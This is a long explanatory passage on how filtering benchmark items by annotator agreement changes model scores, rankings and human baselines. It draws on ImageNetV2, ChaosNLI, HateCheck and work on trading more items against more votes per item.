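A stricter threshold removes many of the items that models get wrong, so their scores usually rise. In the New York University experiment, both models scored higher on the unanimous questions than on the full set in all four groups, even where the gap between their scores and people's widened. The effect can be much larger with photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured it in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* while studying whether models' high scores would hold for new images. Researchers had been tuning their models against the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade, so the team built a new test, now known as ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could.

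### Three tests from one pool of photographs

The researchers downloaded 208,145 photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied almost all of the original test images. Mechanical Turk workers saw 48 photographs at a time, with the definition of one ImageNet class, and selected the photographs that showed it. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The researchers mixed some original ImageNet images into each batch to measure their selection frequencies too.

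They then drew three tests from this pool, each with ten photographs for every one of the 1,000 classes:

- MatchedFrequency imitated the original test. If 40% of the original goldfish images had selection frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images came from that range.
- Threshold0.7 used photographs that at least 70% of workers had selected.
- TopImages used the ten photographs in each class with the highest selection frequencies.

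The researchers checked every photograph themselves and replaced the mislabeled ones, so wrong labels should explain little of the difference between the tests. The next table compares the models' average accuracy on each new test with their accuracy on the original test, which had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

| Test | Change in accuracy, in points | Change if any of five guesses counts | Average selection frequency |
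| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MatchedFrequency | −11.8 | −8.2 | 0.73 |
| Threshold0.7 | −3.2 | −1.2 | 0.85 |
| TopImages | +2.1 | +1.8 | 0.93 |

Average accuracy differs by about 14 points between the first test and the last, although all three tests came from the same pool and contain correctly labelled photographs. That gap is about as large as the one between the best and worst neural networks in the study, excluding AlexNet, a network from 2012, and a few models designed to match it. A score on a filtered test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how strict the filter was.

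### What happened to the order of the models

The models' ranking hardly changed. On MatchedFrequency, PNASNet fell from first place to third and the closely related NASNet rose from fourth to first, but the two were only 0.4 points apart on the original test. Lower in the ranking, most models moved a few places at most. The scores on each of the three new tests also lie close to a straight line when plotted against the original scores.

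Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen, though they stress that it may not be the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty, and the difficulties in a test follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each model has a skill *s*, and its chance of getting an image right rises with the difference between its skill and the image's difficulty. Its accuracy on the whole test is then

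Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A stricter filter lowers μ. This raises every model's accuracy, but a more skilled model still scores higher than a less skilled one.

If σ is the same in both tests, a change in μ moves every model by the same amount on the scale inside Φ. The published scores come close to this:

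| Model | Original test | MatchedFrequency | Drop in points | Drop on the scale inside Φ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |

An easier test can still make good models harder to tell apart. Moving from MatchedFrequency to TopImages raises the score of a model like ResNet-152 by about 0.4 on this scale. With a gain of that size, two models that score 90% and 95% on a loosely filtered test would score about 95.4% and 98.0%. They would keep their order, but the gap between them would shrink from 5 points to 2.6, and chance could more easily reverse their ranking.

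### Why the matched test was so much harder

Every model did much worse on MatchedFrequency than on the original test, although the two should have been about equally hard, because workers selected MatchedFrequency's photographs slightly more often. Over-tuning was an unlikely cause, since it should have hurt the newest models most, and they lost slightly less than the others. Recht and colleagues suspected that the drop came from small differences in how people had chosen the images.

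Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the drop to noise in the votes. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of how many workers in general would select a photograph. The estimate is as likely to be too high as too low for any given photograph, but the errors no longer cancel out once someone picks photographs by their vote counts. A photograph with eight votes out of ten may be one that 80% of workers would select, but it may also be a poorer one that received more votes than expected or a better one that received fewer. Which of these is more likely depends on how many poor and good photographs the pool contains.

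Photographs with the same vote count can have different average true selection frequencies, depending on the pool they come from. In one hypothetical pool, selection frequencies follow the Beta(9, 1) distribution used earlier, with an average of 0.9. In a second, every frequency from 0 to 1 is equally common. By Bayes' rule, photographs with eight votes out of ten have an average true frequency of 0.85 in the first pool and 0.75 in the second.

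The original ImageNet images resemble the first pool because an earlier filter had already removed the poor ones. The Flickr photographs had not been through such a filter. When Recht and colleagues matched the two sets by worker votes, they tended to pair good ImageNet images with Flickr photographs that had received high votes by chance.

The lucky photographs are like the fair coins Engstrom and colleagues describe, which land heads ten times in a row and are mistaken for two-headed coins. Only about one fair coin in a thousand gets ten heads in a row, but a large enough pile will contain many of them.

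The researchers also worked out how the error shrinks with more votes. In their simplified model, true selection frequencies follow Beta(*a*, *b*) in the Flickr pool and Beta(*a* + 1, *b*) in ImageNet, and *n* workers judge each photograph. The matched test then turns out to be a mixture. A share

*n* / (*n* + *a* + *b*)

of it has the distribution that the builders wanted, and the rest has the distribution of the unfiltered pool. If *a* and *b* are both 2, ten votes give a test in which 29% of the photographs are, in effect, an unfiltered sample. Forty votes reduce this to 9%.

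### Counting the votes again

To measure the real difference, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each photograph in MatchedFrequency and in a sample of the original test. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Recht and colleagues had found 71% for the original images and 73% for the new ones, so the new images went from two points ahead to four and a half points behind. Both averages rose, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid about twice as much and only accepted workers with an approval rate above 95%. These changes should not have favoured either set, since workers couldn't tell which set a photograph came from.

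The earlier comparison was lopsided. The 73% for the new images came from the same votes that Recht and colleagues had used to pick them, including all the votes that favored an image by chance, whereas the 71% for the original images came from votes that had played no part in choosing them.

The same bias shows up in the original votes. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five votes per photograph instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14. They also checked the five votes used for matching against the votes they had held back, and found that the matching votes overstated agreement by two to three points. When they used the held-back votes to remove poor photographs from the pool before matching, model accuracy went up, even though the matched photographs had the same vote counts as before.

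They then estimated how models would have scored if the two tests had the same selection frequencies. Reweighting the new photographs by their 40 votes cut the drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty votes are still noisy, and a statistical model that allowed for the remaining noise reduced the drop to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. Another method gave 4.6. By the 3.6-point estimate, about 70% of the original drop came from using noisy votes to match the images, and the rest is unexplained.

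Some of those 3.6 points may have a similar cause. The calculation treats all workers alike, although some select far more photographs than others regardless of what they are shown. Also, two groups of workers had approved the original images, several years apart, while only the later group had approved the new ones. The two groups may have had different ideas of what counts as a good example.

The same threshold therefore gives a harder and more ambiguous test when the candidate items are poor. In the two hypothetical pools, a sixth worker would agree with five unanimous votes 93% of the time in the first pool but only 86% in the second. Two builders could both truthfully report that all five workers had agreed on every item, even though a sixth worker would disagree twice as often on one test as on the other.

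### Fresh workers for the human baseline

Votes used to select an item also cannot measure how well people do on it. When selection requires unanimity, every vote on every surviving item matches the gold label, so the human score computed from those votes is 100% whatever the items are like. The perfect human score on the Story Cloze Test partly reflects this kind of selection.

The mistake is harder to notice with a looser rule because the score looks plausible. The next table assumes that candidates follow Beta(9, 1), and compares the human score a builder would calculate from the five selection votes with the score new workers would get on the same items.

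| Rule | Score from the selection votes | Score of new workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least four of five | 94.4% | 91.5% |
| All five | 100% | 93.3% |

If the builder reused the votes to measure human accuracy, a model that scored 95% on the unanimous items would seem to be five points behind people, even though it was ahead of the average worker. Reusing the votes always overstates human accuracy, and the bias is largest for the strictest filter.

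The pilot study by Nie and colleagues suggests a bias of similar size in real data. On its SNLI items with five matching labels, people would score 100% if the builder reused those labels to measure their accuracy. The new voters disagreed enough that their average score was probably no higher than about 95%, and it was lower if most of the disagreement fell on a few items.

Builders can avoid the bias by setting some votes aside before they filter, as Nangia and colleagues did with six of their ten, or by buying new votes on the finished test. Buying new votes is cheap because a sample of the items is enough. At OCNLI's price of 2.8 cents per label, one new vote on each of 1,000 surviving items would cost $28 and would estimate a human score of about 93% to within 1.6 points. The new votes should come from people who have not seen the items, since someone who judges an item twice is likely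 to repeat the same answer. Choosing these people because they agree with the majority would bring the bias back in another form.

Even a score from new workers applies only to the items that passed the filter. People and models will both do worse on the unfiltered task, but not necessarily by the same amount.

### A hundred votes on each item

Five votes are too few to show how divided people are about an item. For ChaosNLI, published in 2020, Nie and colleagues collected 100 new votes on each of the items they selected from three existing tests, 464,500 votes in all. From SNLI and MultiNLI they took only items on which exactly three of the five original labels had matched. A majority rule keeps these items, and a four-of-five rule removes all of them. Nie and colleagues also included the whole development set of αNLI, in which the task is to read the beginning and end of a short story and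 choose which of two events better explains what happened in between. Each αNLI item originally had a single label.

The new majority label often differed from the old one. In the next table, the last four columns compare people with the best of nine models from 2020. The human figures come from a separate group of workers, who cast another 100 votes on each of 200 items per test. Their majority vote counts as the human answer.

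| Test | Items | Old label overturned | People, old labels | Best model, old labels | People, new labels | Best model, new labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| αNLI | 1,532 | 10.6% | 88.5% | 85.3% | 97% | 84.7% |
| SNLI, three of five | 1,514 | 25.0% | 77.5% | 74.9% | 94% | 78.7% |
| MultiNLI, three of five | 1,599 | 31.8% | 66% | 67.4% | 86% | 63.5% |

If the majority of 100 voters is correct, a three-to-two majority was wrong on a quarter of the contested SNLI items and nearly a third of the contested MultiNLI items. Those errors alone affect 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of MultiNLI's. The true totals must be somewhat higher, because nobody voted again on the items with four or five matching labels.

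The old labels also understated how far the models were behind the majority opinion. On the MultiNLI items, the best model seemed level with the combined judgement of 100 people under the old labels, but was more than 22 points behind under the new ones. The models were trained on labels collected in the same way as the old test labels, which may have helped them predict the old answers even where most people would reject them.

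Nie and colleagues then sorted the items by how much the 100 voters disagreed and divided them into groups of roughly equal size. Accuracy fell steadily from about 90% to about 50% as disagreement rose, and in the most contested groups some models did worse than a rule that always gives the most common label. On this evidence, filtering by agreement would have made the tests much easier for the models of 2020, and developers would have seen few of the models' remaining errors.

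### Harder items or arbitrary labels

The fall from 90% to 50% could mean that the contested items are harder and models lack the ability to answer them. In that case, the filter removes the part of the test that still measures ability. The fall could also mean that the items' gold labels are close to arbitrary, so no reader could do much better and the filter removes only noise. A score of 50% fits either explanation, because a reader with no idea of the answer and a perfect reader of an evenly split item will both often miss the gold label.

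Some labels in ChaosNLI are arbitrary. Kohli found that 28 of the 3,000 sampled items have an exact tie for first place, such as 49 votes for neutral, 49 for contradiction and 2 for entailment. The gold label of these items depended on the order in which the code counted the votes.

Exact ties are rare, but the second group of voters can be used to estimate how many items are nearly tied. When an item is evenly split, two independent groups of 100 will choose the same majority answer only about half the time. The two groups chose differently on 14% of the sampled MultiNLI items. If evenly split items caused all the differences, they would make up about 28% of the contested MultiNLI items. The same reasoning gives 12% for SNLI and 6% for αNLI. These estimates are rough because they are based on only 200 items per test.

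The best model was 22 points behind the second group on MultiNLI, so arbitrary labels in this sense cannot explain all of the models' errors. But a majority that two groups can reproduce is not always the only sensible answer. If 70% of people read an item one way and 30% another, 100 voters will almost always give the same majority, and a model that takes the minority reading will be marked wrong. A group of 100 is also a high standard for comparison, because its majority cancels out individual slips and unusual readings. Judging by the average disagreement on the SNLI items, a single voter would have matched the majority on perhaps three quarters of them, while the best model matched it on 79%.

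We can learn little more about this question from vote counts. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that, for inference tests in general, even a model that predicted the spread of human answers would not explain why readers disagree.

There is more reason to think that low agreement goes with real difficulty for the photographs in ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues had checked the labels by hand and suggest that small objects, odd poses or heavy photo editing may have made some images harder, though they did not test this. They also built a new version of CIFAR-10, a simpler image test with ten classes. People did about equally well on the old and new images that were hardest for models, which suggests that those images were difficult for models rather than unclear.

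Even perfectly clear photographs of nails got low selection frequencies, because workers often confused the class "nail", meaning the metal fastener, with fingernails. Ambiguous photographs can also get high selection frequencies, because the instructions told workers to select a photograph if it showed the named object, whatever else was in it. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse could get every vote for "mouse", but that gold label would still be arbitrary, and a model that answered "keyboard" would be marked wrong. Unanimous votes show that a label fits the image, but not that it is the only label that fits.

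### Newer models

Later studies have found the same pattern in much larger models. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models from the Llama and Mistral families, the largest with 405 billion parameters, on ChaosNLI. The models were more accurate on items where people agreed, and when people disagreed, the models more often chose one of the less popular labels.

The researchers also read 40 of the largest model's supposed mistakes on MultiNLI and found some ambiguity or room for interpretation in every one. In one case, 31 of 100 people had given the same answer as the model. In another, the model's answer matched the majority of the 100 voters and differed only from the old gold label. This supports the view that many contested labels are arbitrary, but the evidence is weaker than a count of 40 out of 40 makes it look. The examples they print come from ChaosNLI,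 whose MultiNLI items Nie and colleagues had picked because people disagreed about them. The researchers give no comparable count for the answers marked correct, some of which were just as debatable.

The nine models Kohli tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, matched the majority of the 100 voters on 64% to 72% of a sample of the MultiNLI items. The best model of 2020 matched the majority on 63.5% of the full set. That is little progress for five years in which models improved greatly at most other tasks, although the older model was trained on more than 900,000 labelled inference items and the newer ones were given only a short instruction.

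All nine models missed 51 of the 1,000 items in that sample. Of these, 36 were in the most disputed third and only 5 in the least disputed. On 22 of the 51, no answer got half the votes, so the gold label was the most popular of three minority views. On average, 35% of people had given the answer that the models preferred. These results suggest arbitrary labels, but other results suggest that the models made real errors. On the remaining 29 items, at least half of the voters agreed on an answer that every model missed. The models also answered "contradiction" on about half of the 51, although it was the gold label for only 16.5% of the whole sample. This looks more like a shared bias than bad luck with ambiguous items.

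Models' uncertainty is only weakly related to disagreement among people. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compared the spread of human and model answers about which emotions a text expresses. For GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two smaller models, the correlation between human and model uncertainty was 0.20 to 0.24. A much older type of model, trained on human labels for the task, reached 0.47. All of the models' answers differed more from the human answers as people agreed less.

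Scores on contested items also depend more on how the researcher words the question. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), most of the models changed their answers between prompts considerably more often on texts that human coders had disagreed about than on other texts. Removing contested items would therefore make a model's score more stable as well as higher, whichever explanation is right for a particular item.

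## Is it better to pay for more items or for more votes per item?

Contested items make scores less stable, but so does having fewer items. A test contains only a sample of the questions its builders could have asked, and a model that scores 85% on one sample might score 83% or 87% on another. Statisticians call this variation sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing its size with every score. If a model gets a share *A* of *n* independent items right, the 95% margin is

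±1.96 × √(*A*(1 − *A*)/*n*).

The New York University experiment had 500 expert-feedback questions before filtering and 271 after requiring unanimity. At 85% accuracy, this widens the margin of error from ±3.1 points to ±4.3. Because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, halving it takes four times as many items.

The formula gives too small a margin of error when items come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller calculated a standard error three times that of the simple formula, because one misreading of a passage tends to cause several wrong answers. Filtering such a test may therefore lose less precision than you would expect from the number of items removed, as long as most passages keep at least one question.

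Researchers usually care more about the difference between two models than about either score. If the models took separate tests of 500 items, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.4 points. When they answer the same items, much of the luck cancels out, because both tend to find the same items easy or hard. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the margin on the difference is usually about the same as the margin on one model's score. By this rule, a four-point lead would be statistically significant on the 500 questions but not on the 271.

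Detecting a smaller lead requires a much larger test. In one of Miller's examples, detecting a three-point difference 80% of the time takes 969 items, assuming researchers can get each model's probability of a correct answer directly from the model. If each model instead gives one answer per item, with some randomness, Miller's other assumptions imply about 3,900 items. Having the models answer each item several times recovers some of the lost precision. With 198 items, going from one answer per item to ten lowers the smallest difference researchers can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

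Some recent tests have fewer than 100 items. Once models solve some of the items, such a test is as noisy as any other of its size, because two equally good models can succeed on different items by luck. One defence of these tests is that nobody can solve such hard problems by guessing. Wang accepts this for a famous open problem, where a single success is impressive.

### When filtering sharpens a comparison

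Filtering makes the better model's lead easier to see, but leaves fewer items to measure it with. A short derivation shows when the gain outweighs the loss.

Suppose a share *q* of *n* candidate items is ambiguous, and that each model has an even chance of matching the gold label on them. An item that lists the same option twice, one of the faults Land and Bikel found, comes close to this. If the better model leads by *d* on the clear items and by nothing on the ambiguous ones, its measured lead shrinks to (1 − *q*)*d*. Let *V* be the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a single item. The standard error of the lead is then √(*V*/*n*), and the ratio of the lead to its standard error is

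(1 − *q*)*d* × √(*n*/*V*).

Now suppose that a filter removes every ambiguous item and some clear ones, for a yield of *y*. If *d* and *V* stay the same, the ratio becomes

*d* × √(*yn*/*V*).

This is larger only if √*y* > 1 − *q*, so the break-even yield is (1 − *q*)². When 10% of the candidates are ambiguous, the break-even yield is 81%. A perfect filter would keep 90%, so filtering breaks even when it also removes a tenth of the clear items. In general, filtering helps if the share of clear items it removes is smaller than the share of candidates that are ambiguous.

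Many unanimity rules don't meet this condition. Requiring unanimity keeps 58% of SNLI's items, so filtering would sharpen a comparison only if at least 24% of the candidates were ambiguous. Requiring four matching labels out of five keeps 83%, which lowers that threshold to 9%.

Real filters also let some ambiguous items through. The next table again uses the 800 clear and 200 evenly split items, with workers making mistakes on 5% of the clear ones. The last column gives the number of unfiltered candidates needed to separate two models as well as the filtered set does.

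| Rule | Surviving items | Equivalent number of unfiltered candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All of three | 736 | 1,000 |
| At least four of five | 857 | 1,115 |
| All of five | 632 | 950 |
| All of ten | 479 | 750 |
| A perfect filter | 800 | 1,250 |

Requiring three unanimous votes neither helps nor hurts the comparison, and requiring five makes it slightly worse. Allowing one dissent in five works best among the real filters, even though it leaves the largest number of ambiguous items in the test.

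The assumption of equal variance is doubtful. Two strong models both get most clear items right, so these items add little noise. If the models choose independently on ambiguous items, they differ on half of them. Let ρ be the variance of an ambiguous item divided by that of a clear one. The break-even yield is then approximately

(1 − *q*)² / (1 − *q* + *q*ρ).

Under Wang's rule, ρ is about 4 for models that get 85% of the clear items right. With 10% ambiguous items, this lowers the break-even yield from 81% to 63%. If both models always choose the same reading, however, ambiguous items add no noise, so the break-even yield rises to 90% and even a perfect filter gains nothing. Kohli's finding that models tend to make the same errors suggests that many real cases fall between these two.

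It is also doubtful that the lead stays the same on the surviving items, because a filter also removes hard items on which models really differ. In the New York University experiment, UnifiedQA led RoBERTa by 9.2 points on the expert-feedback questions under a majority rule and by 7.1 under unanimity. With noise estimated by Wang's rule, the lead fell from 5.6 standard errors to 3.7. It also fell in the baseline group (from 3.9 to 3.2) and the justification group (from 2.9 to 2.0), but rose in the crowd-feedback group (from 4.5 to 5.3). In three of the four groups, keeping the contested questions would therefore have made it easier to tell which of these two models was better.

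### Measuring one model's accuracy

The case for filtering is stronger when researchers want to know how close a single model is to perfect, because ambiguous items limit the score it can reach. Suppose 10% of a test is ambiguous, and a model gets 95% of the clear items and half of the ambiguous ones right. Its expected score is 90.5%, which is 4.5 points too low, and adding more items of the same kind will not correct this. With about 160 items, the sampling margin is also 4.5 points. With 2,000 items, it falls to 1.3 points, so nearly all of the error comes from the ambiguous items.

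A perfect filter with a yield of only 50% would leave 1,000 items and a margin of 1.4 points, and it would remove the whole 4.5-point error. That is an excellent trade if the remaining items are as hard as the ones removed. Vendrow and colleagues cleaned old benchmarks to create what they call "platinum benchmarks". They wanted a score of 100% to be possible, so that any mistake a model still made would show a real weakness.

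### One vote each on more items

The break-even yield treats votes as free, but builders could spend the money for extra votes on more items instead. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, asked how to divide a fixed number of votes when the aim is to find the better of two models on a task with two possible answers. Builders can collect one vote per item and treat it as the gold label, or collect several votes on fewer items and take the majority. Dorner and Hardt proved that one vote per item is best if the budget is large enough. They also checked more than four billion combinations of settings numerically and found no exception at small budgets.

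If each vote is correct with probability *p*, wrong labels multiply the measured lead by 2*p* − 1. At *p* = 0.8, single votes preserve 60% of the lead. A majority of three is correct 90% of the time and preserves 79%, which makes the lead 1.32 times as large as with single votes. Using the same number of votes to label three times as many items once each makes the comparison √3, or 1.73, times as precise. A majority of three never makes the lead more than 1.5 times as large, so adding items is always better.

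Dorner and Hardt did not study filters, but the same calculation works for a unanimity rule. With 3,000 votes and *p* = 0.8 for every item, the options compare as follows:

| Use of 3,000 votes | Items in the test | Share of the lead preserved | Equivalent number of perfectly labelled items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One vote per item | 3,000 | 60% | 1,080 |
| Majority of three | 1,000 | 79% | 630 |
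| Unanimity of three | 520 | 97% | 490 |

Requiring unanimity gives the cleanest labels but the least precise comparison. This example is unfavourable to unanimity because, in it, every item is equally clear and a dissenting vote is always a mistake. Unanimity can beat a majority rule only if dissent is also a sign of ambiguity.

The theorem also assumes that new items cost nothing apart from the votes. This is realistic for someone labelling social media posts, but not for someone who pays writers. At *p* = 0.8, a majority of three is better value than single votes once writing an item costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a vote. The ratio was 1.5 at OCNLI's prices, so the two options would be nearly tied, and almost 7 in WinoGrande, which clearly favours several votes.

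Dorner and Hardt name two other exceptions. One is measuring a single model's accuracy, where wrong labels distort the score however many items there are. The other is a bias in the labels that favours the worse model, for example because that model trained on part of the test set and learned the mistakes in its labels. They also advise builders to first collect several votes per item on a small sample, to check whether the instructions are clear.

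### Many items or many votes

A group at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research has studied the same trade-off for tasks on which people often disagree, such as judging whether a comment is toxic. The group kept every contested item and used the extra votes just to measure opinion on it more precisely, so these studies apply only indirectly to agreement filters.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, which appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026, used votes from four collections:

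- Toxicity has 107,620 social media comments rated by 17,280 people.
- DICES has 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 123 people.
- D3code has 4,554 texts rated for offensiveness by 4,309 people in 21 countries.
- Jobs has 2,000 tweets about work, with five people answering three questions about each. The researchers used two of the questions and treated them as separate datasets.

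No collection has enough votes to test every combination of items and votes, so the researchers simulated new collections. For each simulated item, they drew the probability of every answer from a distribution fitted to the real votes. They drew a set of human votes using these probabilities, and an equal number of answers from each of two models. Model A used the same probabilities as the people, while model B's probabilities contained some random noise. The total number of human votes ranged from 100 to 50,000, with 1 to 500 votes per item. For each combination, the researchers estimated how easily chance could explain model A's lead.

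They compared several ways of scoring the models. Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's most frequent answer matches the most popular human answer. Total variation measures how much the model's full spread of answers differs from the human one. For example, if people split 60–40 and a model splits 90–10 in the same direction, accuracy scores the model as correct, but total variation measures a difference of 0.3 on each answer, or 0.6 in all.

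The next table shows the cheapest combinations of items and votes per item that gave a statistically significant result when model B's probabilities contained 30% noise. The researchers report the total number of votes and the votes per item, and dividing the first by the second gives the approximate number of items.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | 2,500 items × 1 vote | 8 items × 120 votes |
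| DICES | 1,000 items × 1 vote | 6 items × 80 votes |
| D3code | 1,250 items × 2 votes | 7 items × 140 votes |
| Jobs, first question | 250 items × 1 vote | 6 items × 40 votes |
| Jobs, second question | 5 items × 100 votes | 1 item × 240 votes |

For accuracy, one or two votes per item were best on four of the five datasets. More votes make the most popular answer easier to identify, but this raises both models' scores and narrows the gap between them, while having fewer items adds noise. The exception has 12 possible answers, and a single vote probably often misses the most popular one. Total variation benefits from many votes per item because one vote gives almost no information about how opinion is divided.

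A test of eight comments or one tweet would be too small in practice, because real comments differ in topic, language and kind of offence, and a test needs enough of them to cover this variety. In the simulation, every item comes from the same simple distribution, so a handful can represent the rest. The results for total variation are therefore better evidence that extra votes are useful than that a few items are enough.

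The advantage of many votes per item also looks smaller in another of the simulations, which used a total of 2,500 votes on simulated toxicity data. The better model had the higher accuracy in 86% of runs with one vote per item, 70% with five and 56% with 25. By total variation, it won 86% of runs with one vote per item, 77% with ten, and 87% with 250 votes on each of ten items.

Korn and Welty (2026) say in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google's research blog, that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, that benchmark builders often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 votes in total can be enough. This advice suits builders who want to measure the range of opinion. For accuracy, Korn and Welty recommend more items, and their simulations suggest that three to five votes per item are usually too many.

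Spreading votes over more items can work better even when the goal is to predict a range of opinion. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested how well a program could predict the votes of a whole panel after seeing only some of them. Spreading a fixed number of votes evenly over the items beat concentrating them on fewer items at all 15 vote totals tested, and the difference was significant at 14. A second extra vote on an item improved the predictions less than half as much as the first.

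### How many ratings a significance test needs

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper to *Forest vs Tree*, reports similar simulations with numerical ratings, such as toxicity on a five-point scale. Five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures. For one of these, the average distance between a model's rating and the mean human rating, at least 25 people had to rate each of 1,000 items before the difference between two similar models became statistically significant.

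When they instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the human mean, adding items helped more than adding ratings. If one model is off by 0.10 and the other by 0.12, a few more ratings might change the first error to 0.11, but that model would still be closer. Accuracy also scores each item as either right or wrong, which helps explain why adding items is usually better for that metric too.

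Both papers treat all votes as independent, although the same person usually rates many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption by resampling real raters together with their votes, so a rater who finds most things offensive affects many items at once. In the Toxicity data, where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, keeping the batches together meant that a significant difference in accuracy required 2,500 votes instead of 500. Ignoring who cast each vote therefore makes results look more certain than they are.

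The new method also weakens the case for one vote per item. For accuracy, one vote was still best on Toxicity, but 40 were best on DICES and 100 on D3code, compared with one and two in the earlier simulations. The Toxicity result may be partly due to the researchers having only five raters per comment to resample. When they cut DICES to five raters, its results looked much like those for Toxicity.

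Dependence between votes also affects an agreement filter. When the filter requires unanimity, one unusually strict reader who votes on 500 items can remove dozens of clear ones. Builders can limit this damage at little cost by capping the number of items each worker judges.

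## What else does the filter throw away, and what could be done with contested items instead?

An agreement filter usually removes more of some kinds of items than others. If people disagree more about some topics or answers, the finished test covers those less well, and you can't see this from the overall yield. Builders can look for such gaps by comparing the test before and after filtering. They can also keep contested items in use, though every way of doing so has drawbacks.

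### Which items disappear

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem when they built *HATECHECK*, a test for models that detect hate speech. They made most of its 3,901 cases from templates, which are short sentences with a blank for the name of a group, and filled the blanks with seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. Five trained annotators then labelled each case as hateful or not, and at least four had to agree with the intended label.

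Only 22 cases failed. But if the researchers had removed a sentence about one group and kept the same sentence about the other six, they could not have fairly compared a model's accuracy across groups. They therefore removed every case that came from the same templates as the 22, 173 in all. For each unclear case, they removed about seven that had passed.

The researchers also removed a larger share of the non-hateful cases (6.2%) than of the hateful ones (3.6%). The models they tested had particular trouble with non-hateful sentences that resemble hate, such as a post that quotes an insult to condemn it, so the test lost more from the label that was harder for the models.

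Some topics never reached the annotators. The researchers tested only kinds of speech for which they could write cases with a clear label, so they left out humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. One campaigner they interviewed called it "a value judgment thing". A model could therefore get a perfect score on HateCheck and still handle hateful jokes badly.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives enough figures to trace its losses in more detail. Each question describes an event that ends badly and asks whether one person's responsibility or blame for it is high, medium, low or none. The researchers invented some of the stories, using 11 templates, and adapted the others from the Reddit forum that also supplied posts for ETHICS. Two social psychologists independently answered all 8,800 questions, half in English and half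 in Chinese. The researchers removed the 1,161 questions (13%) on which the psychologists disagreed.

Yu and colleagues report that the broad composition of the test stayed similar. The share of invented stories rose from 60.7% to 62.5%. The shares of the three kinds of relationship between characters moved by at most 1.1 percentage points, and the shares of factors such as intention and obligation moved by at most 2.4. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of answers changed more.

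However, a group's share can change only slightly even when the filter removes much of the group, especially if the group is small. The next table, calculated from their counts, shows how much of each group the filter removed.

| Questions | Before | After | Removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 4,400 | 3,837 | 13% |
| Chinese | 4,400 | 3,802 | 14% |
| Stories from Reddit | 3,456 | 2,863 | 17% |
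| Invented stories, two laboratory templates | 1,024 | 645 | 37% |
| Invented stories, nine other templates | 4,320 | 4,131 | 4% |
| Blame in invented stories, answer "high" or "none" | 1,195 | 1,148 | 4% |
| Blame in invented stories, answer "low" | 744 | 639 | 14% |
| Blame in invented stories, answer "medium" | 733 | 550 | 25% |

Language made almost no difference. But two thirds of the losses among invented stories come from two templates about laboratory accidents, including one in which molten metal scalds a student. Each template produces dozens of similar stories, so a single unclear detail could have caused hundreds of disagreements. The published comparison by type of relationship doesn't show this because it groups the laboratory stories with others on which the experts nearly always agreed.

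The filter also removed many more middling judgements than extreme ones, partly because "medium" has a neighbouring answer on both sides and "high" has only one. The loss rates for each answer are approximate, because the counts before filtering include one answer per question even where the experts gave two. But the remaining questions clearly contain fewer of the borderline cases in which someone deserves part of the blame.

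### The case for a single right answer, and the case against

Yu and colleagues filtered their questions because they wanted to score models by exact match, which requires one reference answer, and because they did not want to force the experts to agree on ambiguous cases. Röttger and colleagues excluded their 22 cases for a similar reason. On this view, a test that marks answers right or wrong should contain only items that have a right answer, and contested items belong in a different kind of test.

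Critics reply that for many tasks the contested items are part of what the test claims to measure. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty have argued since the early 2010s that disagreement among annotators carries information about the material. They and their colleagues, including Dumitrache and Inel, object in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) that enforcing consensus creates "artificial data that is neither general nor reflects the ambiguity" in the material.

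Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, makes the same case for data, training and evaluation together. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that only one view can be right. The term covers plausible differences in how people label an item, but not errors such as slips of attention. Plank objects that filtering wastes data, and cites a 2015 study in which training only on high-agreement items could make a model worse.

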